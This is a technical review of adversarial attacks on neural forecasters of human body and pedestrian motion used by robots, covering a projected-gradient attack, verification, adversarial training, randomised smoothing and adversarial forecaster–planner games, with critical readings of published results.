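### Chosen errors and random errors

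A constant-velocity forecaster shows why the arrangement of the errors matters. At 25 poses a second, it predicts a hand's position 0.4 seconds ahead by adding ten times the last step to the last position $p_0$. With $p_{-1}$ as the position before that, the forecast is

$$\hat p=p_0+10\,(p_0-p_{-1})=11\,p_0-10\,p_{-1}$$

If both positions are 3 millimetres too far right, the forecast is also 3 millimetres too far right. But if $p_0$ is 3 millimetres too far right and $p_{-1}$ is 3 millimetres too far left, the forecast is off by 33 + 30 = 63 millimetres. Random errors spread evenly between −3 and 3 millimetres typically produce a forecast error of about 26 millimetres.

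Chosen errors do more damage than random ones, and the gap grows with the number of inputs, because random errors partly cancel while chosen ones all push the forecast the same way. For a forecaster that adds up 660 input numbers with equal weights, the worst errors within a limit do about 44 times as much damage as typical random ones. Real networks are not weighted sums and don't weight their inputs equally, so this figure only illustrates the effect. Tests with random noise therefore can't show how much damage the worst small error would do, and the small increases in error that *Scriboora* reports for noisy poses don't show it either.

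Small errors in the observed poses are a different problem from unusual human behaviour. When a worker lunges for a falling part, the cameras may report the movement correctly, but the forecaster was trained on few examples like it. In an attack, the worker does something ordinary and the reported poses are slightly wrong. A safety check based only on the hand's last position and a speed limit is hardly affected, since an error of 3 millimetres in each coordinate adds about 5 millimetres to the radius of the reachable set. A calibrated region around a forecast has no such protection, because an attacker who picks the most damaging input breaks the assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration data.

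### An attack on forecasters of body poses

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*, describe what they believe was the first attack on human motion forecasters. They look for an altered movement $X'$ that solves

$$\max_{X'}\;L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(X'),Y\bigr)-\lambda\,(L_{\text{temp}}+L_{\text{BL}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert X'-X\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\,S$$

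$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the MPJPE averaged over all the predicted poses. The scale $S$ is roughly the shortest side of a box around the body, about 30 to 40 centimetres, so the same $\varepsilon$ works for recordings in different units. Each coordinate may move by 3 to 4 millimetres at the smallest limit, $\varepsilon=0.01$, and by 15 to 20 millimetres at the largest, $\varepsilon=0.05$.

The other two terms keep the altered movement plausible. $L_{\text{temp}}$ penalises changes in each joint's speed and acceleration, because jumpy joints would make the person appear to shake. $L_{\text{BL}}$ penalises changes in bone length, because a forearm that stretches from one pose to the next is easy to spot. The bone-length term comes from *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), which describes attacks on networks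 that recognise a person's action from their skeleton. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The search is a form of *projected gradient descent*:

1. It starts from a small random change to the observed poses.
2. It runs the forecaster and calculates, for each coordinate, whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the objective.
3. It moves every coordinate in the better direction by a tenth of the limit.
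4. It cuts back any coordinate that has gone past the limit, then returns to the second step, 50 times in all.

Duan and colleagues attacked four networks. The first, a graph network by Mao and colleagues, represents joint paths as cosine waves. The second, TrajectoryCNN, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the table of joint positions. The third, HRI, is a graph network that uses attention to find similar stretches earlier in the recording. The fourth, Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN, forecasts the movement and also names the activity. The team trained the first two networks with 10 observed poses and with 50, to see whether a longer history helps.

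They used three datasets: Human3.6M, CMU-Mocap, which includes more sports, and 3DPW, which has varied indoor and outdoor activities. For Human3.6M, they tested on eight clips of each of 15 activities, all performed by one actor.

| Forecaster and number of observed poses | Human3.6M | CMU-Mocap | 3DPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, 10 | 61.3 → 154.6 | 46.8 → 107.5 | 65.7 → 103.9 |
| Graph network, 50 | 66.7 → 100.8 | 43.1 → 92.2 | 65.1 → 91.8 |
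| TrajectoryCNN, 10 | 60.6 → 208.0 | 42.5 → 118.7 | 60.0 → 129.2 |
| TrajectoryCNN, 50 | 58.6 → 193.3 | 43.3 → 103.6 | 61.4 → 109.0 |
| HRI, 50 | 58.3 → 178.2 | 43.2 → 148.8 | 85.9 → 185.9 |
| Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN, 50 | 65.5 → 110.3 | 47.5 → 69.3 | not tested |

*Mean per-joint position error at 400 milliseconds, in millimetres, before and after the smallest attack. From Duan and colleagues.*

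Across all forecast horizons, the smallest attack raised the error by 22 to 295 per cent. The smallest increase, from 111 to 136 millimetres, was for TrajectoryCNN with 50 poses on 3DPW, one second ahead. The largest, from 24 to 93 millimetres, was for TrajectoryCNN with 10 poses on Human3.6M, 160 milliseconds ahead.

On Human3.6M, every attacked network had a larger error at 400 milliseconds than a forecaster that repeats the last observed pose, which has a published error of 88.2 millimetres. The same attack could raise that forecaster's error by at most about 6 millimetres. The comparison is approximate because the clips differ, but it suggests that the attack exploits the same ability that lets the networks outperform the simpler forecaster.

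Errors in the last few poses harm the forecast most, as in the constant-velocity example. When Duan and colleagues changed only the first three of the graph network's ten input poses, its error at 400 milliseconds rose from 62.0 to 64.5 millimetres. Changing only the last pose raised it to 104.1 millimetres. HRI's input is two seconds of movement, or 50 poses, and changing only the last two raised its error from 58.3 to 155.3 millimetres.

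The alterations are hard to notice in a single pose, but Duan and colleagues report that the skeleton seems to shake when they animate it. They also report that bodies in the resulting forecasts collapse or move in impossible ways. In one example, all the forecasters turned sitting into standing. A robot could reject some of these forecasts as physically implausible, but it could not reject a forecast of somebody standing up on those grounds, because that movement is plausible.

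### What made some forecasters sturdier

To explain the differences between the networks, Duan and colleagues say they think a graph gives a network prior knowledge of the body's structure, which limits how far an attack can distort a forecast, and that learning to identify the activity helps in a similar way. They consider attention a weakness, because an attack can direct it to the wrong part of the recording. A longer history usually helped, as did training data with varied and vigorous movement.

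The evidence for these explanations is thin. Comparing the graph network with TrajectoryCNN can't show whether the graph is the cause, because only the graph network turns joint paths into cosine waves. HRI was the most fragile network on CMU-Mocap and 3DPW, but TrajectoryCNN was more fragile on Human3.6M. Learning to name the activity also helps less as the attack grows. On Human3.6M, with the largest limit on the attack, Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN's error at 400 milliseconds was 279 millimetres, which is less than TrajectoryCNN's 383 with the same history but far too large for a robot working beside people.

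The point about training data has some support from traffic forecasting. *STEP* (2025) reports that attacks harmed three models less when they were trained on a large, varied dataset than on a smaller set of roundabout recordings, but a fourth model didn't fit this pattern.

Choosing a network by its accuracy alone can mean choosing a more fragile one. On Human3.6M, HRI had the lowest error at 400 milliseconds without an attack, but its error tripled under attack. The graph network with 50 poses had the highest error without an attack and was the least affected by one. Six networks are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

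### What an attack proves

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error $W(X)$. If the search finds an input that makes the forecast wrong by 155 millimetres, then $W(X)$ is at least 155 millimetres. It may be far larger, because the search follows slopes from a single starting point and can stop at an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

Duan and colleagues' results suggest that the perturbations they describe as the worst case are not actually the worst possible. For the graph network's forecasts of eating, the error at 400 milliseconds fell from 196 to 178 millimetres when the limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05. Their four published errors, from 80 to 400 milliseconds, also fell on average, from 129 to 125 millimetres. A wider limit allows everything a narrower one does, so the true worst-case error can't fall as the limit rises. The plausibility terms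 might explain a little of the drop, but the search probably missed worse inputs.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a forecaster is safe, because a better search might succeed. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which is about forecasting vehicles, explains that the random draws in generative forecasters can hide the gradients that the search follows. A forecaster can therefore look robust only because it is hard to attack in the usual way. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that stronger attacks have defeated forecasters that researchers had considered robust.

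Proving that a forecaster is safe requires an upper bound on its error, which comes from *verification*. A verifier analyses all the inputs within the limit at once and proves that none can raise the error above some value. If an attack finds an error of 155 millimetres and a verifier proves that no error exceeds 400, the true worst case lies between the two. An engineer has to use the 400 millimetres to set the arm's distance from the worker, because errors larger than 155 may exist.

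The attack also requires the network's internal weights, control over every coordinate of the observed poses, and the person's actual future movement, because the objective measures the forecast's distance from that movement. An intruder who could rewrite a robot's input data might find it easier to remove the person from it. No worker could produce the changes by moving, since they would have to place more than 20 joints to the millimetre 25 times a second. The test makes more sense as a measure of the forecaster's sensitivity than as a likely threat.

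Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attackers can easily build attacks without knowing the forecaster, although its data are series such as road traffic and river flow, not human movement. An attacker who doesn't know the true future could try to push the forecast away from the network's prediction for the unaltered input. In ordinary use, camera errors are often much larger than 3 millimetres. These errors follow patterns, for example when a robot arm hides an elbow in the same way for several images, although they are not chosen to do harm.

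In *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks*, Medina and Loh (2024) misled forecasters with small perturbations, and also by rotating or shifting the whole skeleton, which leaves the distances between joints unchanged. A camera knocked slightly out of position could have a similar effect without any attacker.

The software that finds the joints is vulnerable too. Mroczek and Kepski (2026) degraded the output of four pose estimators by adding limited noise to video frames, without access to the networks' internals (*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation*).

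Few studies since 2025 seem to have tested attacks on forecasters of whole-body poses, or defenses against them. Most recent work concerns the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, including *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025). The studies of body poses measure only how wrong the forecast becomes, which doesn't show how often an attack would lead to a collision. For example, a forecast that wrongly predicts that the worker will stand up may just make the arm stop. An attack designed to increase the robot's cost function instead of the forecast error would test the risk of collision more directly.

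### Training on the worst inputs

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. In place of the ordinary average error, training minimises the average of the worst errors:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\bigr)$$

The inner maximization finds an attack on the current network. The outer minimization adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to forecast correctly despite that attack, and the next round attacks the adjusted network. If each attack takes 50 steps, training needs roughly 50 times as much computation. Training also protects the network only against attacks that the inner search finds, so a network trained on weak attacks can remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

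Making a network resist these attacks usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary data. One reason to expect this for a robot is that a lunge begins with very small movements. A hand that speeds up evenly from rest to 2 metres per second in 0.4 seconds moves only 4 millimetres in the first 40 milliseconds, about as far as the smallest attack is allowed to move one coordinate. A network that learns to ignore such differences in the last pose may also notice a lunge later. Training on recordings with many sudden starts might reduce the problem, but the first image of a lunge and an attacked image of a resting hand can look the same.

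Duan and colleagues recommend adversarial training for body-pose forecasters but didn't test it. They also warn against using their attack with a wide limit, because it can move the last observed pose so far that the pose no longer joins up with the recorded future. The network would then learn movements that no human body makes.

The best-documented results are for vehicles and date from 2022. Cao and colleagues found that plain adversarial training was unstable because the attacked inputs keep changing as the network changes. They showed the danger with a generative network that had to complete an image of a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. When trained on attacked quarters, the network learned to ignore them and drew the same digit for every input. A forecaster that failed in this way would predict typical movements regardless of what the person was doing.

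They removed the randomness from the forecaster while searching for attacks, which made the attacks stronger. They trained on both clean and attacked data, and penalised the network when its internal descriptions of the clean and attacked versions of a scene differed. They also used a model of how vehicles move to generate additional realistic paths. Together, these changes improved the performance of a forecaster called AgentFormer by 46 per cent under attack and worsened it by 3 per cent on clean data. They report that a planner using the more robust forecaster had no collisions or off-road driving under attack in their tests.

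These percentages may not apply to hand movements at a workbench. The model that generated the additional paths relies on limits to how abruptly a vehicle can change direction, and a hand can do so more abruptly.

### Using experts to label confusing inputs

Adversarial training assumes that a small change to the input leaves the right answer the same. This is usually true of photographs but less often of movements, because a small change in a wrist's path can turn a reach for one part into a reach for another. In *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, Liu and Liu (2021) developed *iterative adversarial data augmentation*, which accounts for such changes in the right answer. Their networks classify movements into a few intentions, such as reaching for a piece or assembling.

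For each training example $x_0$, the method looks for the closest input that changes the network's answer:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x')\ne f_\theta(x_0),\;\;\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

If a tiny change to the observed movement is enough to ruin the forecast, the network is probably unreliable for similar inputs. Liu and Liu find these inputs by *neural network verification*, which uses the network's structure instead of only following gradients. Each unit in their networks returns either zero or a linear function of its input, so some verifiers can turn the search into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and solve it exactly, which takes a lot of computation. Others compute a bound on the solution, which is faster.

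An expert then decides which movement the new input shows. If the wrist is still reaching, the network was wrong to change its answer, and training on the example makes it steadier. If the movement has become a different one, the network learns from the example where the real boundary lies. The method keeps the expert-checked examples and searches for more confusing inputs near them. To save the experts work, it automatically gives inputs very close to the original the same label, but discards these automatically labeled examples at the next round in case some labels are wrong.

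In the first test, a person built objects from LEGO pieces, and the network was given about 0.3 seconds of both wrists' movement. It was trained on the person's first two trials and predicted the third. After 5,000 passes through the data, it was right 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 for ordinary training and 84.0 for a method that makes the network provably steady around each training example. In the second test, the network used camera images to predict whether a person wanted the robot to hand over a tool. It was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 for ordinary training and 87.7 for the provably steady method.

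Liu and Liu emphasise a gain of more than 10 percentage points, which comes from the LEGO test. In that test, accuracy under ordinary training fell towards the end because the network began to memorise the examples. Ordinary training peaked at 85.9 per cent after 1,000 passes, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 6 points. Both tests measured accuracy on ordinary recordings, not under attack, so they support the method more as a way to learn from little data than as a defence. The method also took far longer to train and needed far more human effort.

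Liu and Liu list forecasting the movement itself as future work. Experts would find this harder because they can tell whether an altered path still looks like a reach for the screw box, but can't say to the centimetre where the hand would have been 0.4 seconds later.

### Certified limits on the damage

For pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. Their method, *randomised smoothing*, runs the forecaster on many copies of the observed path, each with different random noise, and combines the results. It counts a forecast as safe if its average distance from the true path is at most $s$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $\underline{p}$ of the noisy forecasts is safe, where $\underline{p}$ is more than half, then no perturbation smaller than

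$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

can make most of them unsafe. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. With noise of 10 centimetres and a share of 99 per cent, $R$ is about 23 centimetres. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so 23 centimetres is a budget for the whole observed path and not for each position.

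The guarantee's effect on accuracy varies between forecasters. With the strongest noise, the average error of one forecaster rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while two others became slightly more accurate, probably because combining many forecasts removes odd ones. The guarantee applies only to the combined forecaster, not to the original network. Computing it requires knowing how the person actually moved next, so an engineer can use it on recordings but not while the robot is working.

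The main results on pedestrian recordings in metres treat a forecast as safe if its average error is at most 2 metres, which is too loose to be useful at a bench. Body poses would also be harder to protect because of the noise required. A change of 3.3 millimetres in each of 660 coordinates has a total size of about 85 millimetres. Even if all of 10,000 noisy forecasts were safe, $R$ would be only about 3.2 times $\sigma$, so covering that attack would take noise of about 26 millimetres in every coordinate. Between two successive poses, noise of that size looks like a speed of almost 1 metre per second, as fast as the hand the robot has to avoid.

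## Training a forecaster against an adversary

Two groups have trained forecasters with an adversary that tries to increase the robot's cost function instead of the forecast error. In one method, a second network alters the observed history so that the robot acts badly, and the forecaster learns to predict well despite the changes. In the other, the forecaster is the adversary. It proposes futures that would disrupt the robot's plan, and the planner learns to handle them. Both methods are *zero-sum games*, in which one network's gain is the other's loss.

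### An adversary that alters the history

Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022), in *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, studied a robot with a forecaster and a controller, a program that picks the cheapest movement given the forecast. They added a small network, the adversary, that takes in the recorded history $s_H$ and returns an altered version $s_H'$. The forecaster receives only the altered version and predicts $\hat s_F$, while the true future is $s_F$. Let $\hat u$ be the movement the controller picks with this forecast, and $u$ the one it would pick if it knew the true future. The overall cost is

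$$J=J^{C}(\hat u)-J^{C}(u)+\lambda_f\lVert s_F-\hat s_F\rVert^2-\lambda_a\lVert s_H-s_H'\rVert^2$$

where $J^C$ is the robot's control cost in the true future. The first two terms together give the extra cost of acting on a wrong forecast. The third penalises the forecast error, and the last charges the adversary for the size of its changes. If $\lambda_a=10$, moving one recorded coordinate by 10 centimetres costs the adversary 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the change pays only if it raises the other terms by more than that. The attacks on body poses had a fixed limit for every coordinate. Here the adversary can make a large change if the damage is worth the price.

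Training looks for forecaster settings $\theta_f$ and adversary settings $\theta_a$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\max_{\theta_a}\;J(\theta_f,\theta_a)$$

Suppose a robot at position 0 has to follow a target, and its cost is the squared distance to the target plus a control cost equal to the square of its own movement. If the target will be at 10 centimetres, the best movement is 5 centimetres, which costs 25 + 25 = 50. With a forecast of 20 centimetres, the robot moves 10 centimetres and reaches the target exactly, but the cost is 100. With a forecast of 0, it stays still and the cost is also 100. The extra cost is 50 in both cases, half the squared forecast error.

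The controllers in the experiments use linear models of motion and quadratic costs. For such controllers, the extra cost depends only on squares and products of the forecast errors, unless the robot reaches a limit on its position or acceleration. The adversary therefore comes close to attacking the plain forecast error. An error and its opposite also add the same cost, even if one is more dangerous than the other.

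A collision cost could replace the tracking cost in principle. But Agarwal and colleagues compute their gradients with software for convex optimisation problems, and avoiding a person isn't a convex problem, because an arm can pass on either side of a hand but not through it.

### Where the training settles

The aim of the training is a *local Nash equilibrium*, a pair of settings $(\theta_f^*,\theta_a^*)$ that neither network can improve on with a small change. For all settings close enough to the pair,

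$$J(\theta_f^*,\theta_a)\;\le\;J(\theta_f^*,\theta_a^*)\;\le\;J(\theta_f,\theta_a^*)$$

At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary raises the loss and no small change to the forecaster lowers it. A very different adversary might still do more harm, so even a true local equilibrium does not bound the harm an adversary could do.

Gradient training may also stop at a point that isn't a local equilibrium. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) describes a toy game in which ordinary gradient methods can end at any of three local equilibria or at a fourth point that isn't one. The paper offers a method that can settle only at local equilibria. Agarwal and colleagues considered the method too complex and slow for their networks and used Adam, a standard optimiser, instead.

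They then checked whether they had reached an equilibrium by testing that the slopes were zero and that the curvature was nowhere negative for the forecaster and nowhere positive for the adversary. Where the cost is smooth, every local equilibrium passes this test, but so do some other points. For example, $\theta^3$ has zero slope and zero curvature at $\theta=0$, yet a small step to the left lowers it. A stricter test, requiring positive curvature in every direction for the forecaster and negative curvature in every direction for the adversary, would guarantee a local equilibrium. These networks can't pass it, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so some directions are always flat.

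### Synthetic series and lane changes

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on random series generated by a formula and on lane changes in a driving simulator. More than 19 volunteers took part in 1,105 trials, in which two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road. The forecaster predicted the path of the robot's own car from the histories of both cars, and the controller followed that path. The adversary could alter only the other car's history.

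| | Synthetic series | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test examples | 4,000 and 1,000 | 500 and 100 |
| Steps observed and forecast | 25 and 25 | 20 and 20 |
| Weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_a$ | 2 | 10 |
| Training rounds until it settled | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Unfamiliar test data | noise variance of 0.05 instead of 0.01 | speeds above 35 m/s |
| Improvement over training with random noise | 50.81% | 30.14% |

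*Set-up and results of the two experiments, from Agarwal and colleagues.*

The improvements are in the overall cost $J$ on the unfamiliar data. They aren't evidence about collisions, because the control cost doesn't include the distance between the cars. On familiar test data, the forecaster did about as well as one trained without extra data, and slightly worse than forecasters trained on more real examples or on copies with random noise added.

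The lane-change result is good evidence that the method helps when speeds are higher than in training. It is weaker evidence about unusual decisions, because the test set doesn't single out drivers like the one in the paper's motivating example, who slows down and then speeds up again. The random noise in the comparison had a fixed size, and a better-chosen size might have narrowed the gap. Agarwal and colleagues report that training settled slowly and was sensitive to the weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_a$.

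### A forecaster that proposes the dangers

An altered history represents a sensor error or an incomplete record, not a person who suddenly does something dangerous. Kedia and colleagues built a game to address that second problem in the same paper that criticised likelihood training. They argue that people also plan for unlikely events. A driver passing a cyclist leaves room for a swerve, even though hardly any cyclists swerve. Recordings of careful people therefore contain information about dangers that never happened.

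The game needs recordings of a *demonstrator*, somebody who moves among other people the way the robot should. In a context $\phi$, the demonstrator made the movement $\xi_R$ and the other person made the movement $\xi_H$. The forecaster $P_\theta$ proposes a future $\hat\xi_H$ for the other person, and the planner $P_\psi$ answers with a robot movement $\hat\xi_R$. With the cost $c$ as before, the game is

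$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Bigl[\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\xi_H\sim P_\theta,\;\hat\xi_R\sim P_\psi(\cdot\mid\hat\xi_H,\phi)}\,c(\hat\xi_R,\hat\xi_H)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\xi_H\sim P_\theta,\;\xi_R\sim P}\,c(\xi_R,\hat\xi_H)\Bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P)\bigr]\le\delta$$

The forecaster searches for futures in which the robot's plan performs worse than the demonstrator's movement would have, and the planner adjusts the plan to reduce the difference.

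The constraint keeps the futures close to recorded behaviour. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), the measure that likelihood training minimises. For two distributions $Q$ and $P$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same and grows as $Q$ gives more weight to events that are rare under $P$. Suppose cyclists swerve 1 per cent of the time. A forecaster that gives a swerve a probability of 10 per cent has a divergence of 0.14 from real behaviour, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a divergence of 1.61. A limit $\delta$ of 0.2 would let the forecaster raise the probability of a swerve to about 12 per cent.

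The limit applies to the average divergence over contexts, so the forecaster can concentrate all its divergence in a few of them. A divergence of 2 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest averages 0.2, which meets the limit. In that tenth, the forecaster can give the swerve a probability of about 58 per cent.

### Why the demonstrator's cost is subtracted

Suppose a robot car 1.8 metres wide plans to pass a cyclist 0.6 metres wide with a gap of 0.8 metres. In the recording, a human driver moved partly out of the lane and left 1.5 metres. If the cyclist veers one metre towards the car, they hit the robot car but would have missed the human driver's car by half a metre. The plan did worse than a careful driver, so this future counts in the game. If the cyclist jumps three metres the same way, they hit the car in either case. This future doesn't count, because the human driver couldn't have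 avoided the collision either.

Without the subtraction, the forecaster would gain just as much from the three-metre jump. The planner could lower its cost only by staying far behind the cyclist, and the robot would freeze, as it can under full worst-case planning. The subtraction directly affects only which futures the forecaster proposes, because the planner can't change what the demonstrator did.

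The example is exact if every collision has a cost of 1. In their experiments, Kedia and colleagues used a graded cost from CHOMP, a path-planning method. This cost starts to rise when the distance $d$ between robot and person falls below a margin $\epsilon$. Once they overlap, $d$ is negative and the cost is $-d+\epsilon/2$, so it grows with the depth of the overlap. The table compares the two costs for the cyclist at the end of the swerve, with a margin of 20 centimetres.

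| Cyclist moves towards the car by | Hits the plan | Hits the demonstrator | Difference if a collision costs 1 | Difference with the graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | yes | no | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 m | yes | yes | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 m | yes | yes | 0 | −0.7 |

With the graded cost, a two-metre swerve counts more than twice as much as a one-metre one because its collision with the plan is deeper, even though it hits both cars. The subtraction still removes the three-metre jump, but it doesn't cleanly separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, so the limit on the divergence is also needed to separate them.

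### The losses and the training loop

Kedia and colleagues turn the game into one loss for each network. In round $i$, the forecaster minimises

$$\ell^{i}(P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\xi_H\sim P_\theta}\bigl[c(\xi_R,\hat\xi_H)-c(\hat\xi_R^{\,i},\hat\xi_H)\bigr]-\lambda\log P_\theta(\xi_H\mid\phi)\Bigr]$$

and the planner minimises

$$\ell^{i}(P_\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\xi_R\sim P_\psi(\cdot\mid\hat\xi_H^{\,i},\phi)}\bigl[c(\hat\xi_R,\hat\xi_H^{\,i})-c(\xi_R,\hat\xi_H^{\,i})\bigr]\Bigr]$$

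Here $\hat\xi_R^{\,i}$ and $\hat\xi_H^{\,i}$ are the plan and the forecast from the current round. If each collision has a penalty of 1, the one-metre swerve adds −1 to the forecaster's loss and +1 to the planner's. If the planner then widens its gap to 1.2 metres, the same swerve adds nothing to either loss, and the forecaster must predict a different movement to cause a collision. The $\lambda$ term replaces the limit $\delta$ by rewarding the forecaster for assigning high probability to the recorded movement.

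Training goes as follows:

1. Train the forecaster by maximum likelihood, and the planner to move like the demonstrator.
2. Run both networks on the recordings and store their forecasts and plans.
3. Change the planner's settings slightly so that it does better against the stored forecasts.
4. Change the forecaster's settings slightly so that the stored plans do worse compared with the demonstrator.
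5. Go back to the second step for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the last version of each network.

Throughout the game, the networks also receive a reward for matching recorded movements. The planner probably needs this reward, because the collision cost does not reward it for reaching its goal.

### Results among simulated and recorded pedestrians

Kedia and colleagues tested the method in CrowdNav, a simulator in which a robot moves among five simulated people, who in this setting ignore it. The demonstrator was another program that had learned to navigate by trial and error, rewarded for avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. The researchers collected 5,000 episodes, trained on half and tested on the rest. The networks used two seconds of movement to forecast the next two.

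The experiments also used ETH-UCY, five sets of recordings of real pedestrians, with four sets for training and the fifth for testing. The networks received 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. No robot appears in these recordings, so each pedestrian takes a turn as the "robot".

In both settings, the plans had much higher collision costs against the adversarial forecasts than against the ordinary forecasts or people's actual movements, so the forecaster did learn to predict dangerous behaviour. The planner trained against this forecaster had lower collision costs than the ordinary planner against people's actual movements. In CrowdNav, its costs and collision rates were also lower against both kinds of forecast. The paper shows the costs and rates only as bar charts. The error ranges are wider on ETH-UCY, which Kedia and colleagues attribute to noisy recordings and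 varied behaviour.

| Network | CrowdNav, average error | CrowdNav, final error | ETH-UCY, average error | ETH-UCY, final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster | 0.268 | 0.371 | 0.387 | 0.947 |
| Adversarial forecaster | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.950 |
| Ordinary planner | 0.184 | 0.268 | 0.387 | 0.947 |
| Planner trained in the game | 0.193 | 0.283 | 0.391 | 0.956 |

*Average and final displacement error in metres, from Kedia and colleagues.*

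The adversarial forecaster's average error is less than 2 centimetres higher than the ordinary one's on both tests. The difference could come from a tiny shift in every forecast or a shift of about 2 metres in one forecast out of a hundred, and only large shifts in the right places would warn a planner of a swerve. The ordinary planner and the ordinary forecaster have identical errors on ETH-UCY, probably because both predict where a pedestrian will walk there.

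Some of the evidence in CrowdNav comes from testing the planner against the forecaster it trained with. Agarwal and colleagues likewise used the final version of their own adversary to make their synthetic test. A harder test would freeze the planner and train a new forecaster against it from scratch. If the collision cost then rose sharply, the planner would have learned to handle only one opponent.

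### Whether demonstrators guard against the right dangers

The game assumes that the demonstrator's movement shows which dangers are worth guarding against. A driver who leaves 1.5 metres may be allowing for a swerve or may just have a wide lane, but treating both cases the same does little harm. It is worse if the recorded driver leaves only half a metre, because the one-metre swerve then hits both that driver's car and the planner's, and the game gives the planner no incentive to leave more room.

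In CrowdNav, Kedia and colleagues' demonstrator can only have learned to guard against the behavior of simulated people, who follow fixed rules for walking to a goal. Pedestrians are also doubtful models for a robot to copy. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction-Merged Motion Planning* that recordings of people with other people contain different interactions from recordings of people with robots. A pedestrian may leave little room because the other person will also step aside, which people may not do for a robot.

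At a workbench, the demonstrator would have to show how an arm should move next to a worker. A second person could demonstrate with their own arm, but people can pull back faster than many robots can brake. The remotely controlled arm in Kedia and colleagues' *InteRACT* recordings would be a better demonstrator. Unlike *InteRACT*, the game doesn't model how people respond to the robot's plan, so the cyclist's swerve doesn't depend on where the car is going.

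### Whether the limit keeps the futures plausible

Predicting unrecorded movements affects the published limit far more than the training loss. The limit uses $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\|P)$, which averages over the forecaster's futures and is infinite if the forecaster gives any probability to something that never happens under $P$. The likelihood term in the loss corresponds to $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\theta)$, which averages over recorded futures and changes little when the forecaster adds others. If a forecaster gives 10 per cent to a jump that no cyclist ever makes and otherwise matches real behaviour, the divergence in the limit is infinite, but the one in the loss is only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.11$.

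If $P$ meant the recordings themselves, the limit, taken literally, would also rule out dangerous movements missing from the recordings. The loss allows those movements, along with movements that no body could make. Kedia and colleagues consider their examples plausible, but their only measure of plausibility is the displacement errors.

This problem is smaller in the experiments, because the ETH-UCY forecaster returns a single path for each person instead of a distribution over several. With a bell curve of fixed width around that path, both divergences reduce to the squared distance between the forecast and the recorded path, so an absurd jump would incur a large penalty. But the forecaster can only shift its one path towards the danger or leave it alone.

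The graded cost also limits which dangers the training can find, because it is flat beyond the margin, like ManiCast's stirring cost. If the margin is 20 centimetres and the cyclist's forecast path stays 80 centimetres from the plan, the collision cost has no gradient to move the forecast towards a swerve. The training is therefore likely to work mainly by turning near misses into collisions.

Driving research has measured the tension between danger and realism more directly. *CounterScene* (2026) generates dangerous traffic by altering one selected road user and removing the behaviour that kept the scene safe. At 8 to 10 seconds, it produced collisions in 22.7 per cent of cases, compared with 12.3 per cent for CCDiff, an earlier generator. Its average deviation from the recordings was also lower, at 1.88 compared with 2.09. This suggests that futures can be more dangerous without being further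 from real behaviour, though the average deviation can be low simply because most road users in the scene behave as usual.

### From the theory to two neural networks

Kedia and colleagues claim that an approximate equilibrium of their game would guarantee a planner almost as good as the demonstrator. The reasoning comes from *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), which bounds how much worse a learner performs than the expert it imitates. In the cyclist game, the forecaster may choose the distribution of real behaviour, because its divergence from itself is zero. A planner that does at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the demonstrator against every allowed forecaster therefore does at most $\varepsilon$ worse against real behaviour.

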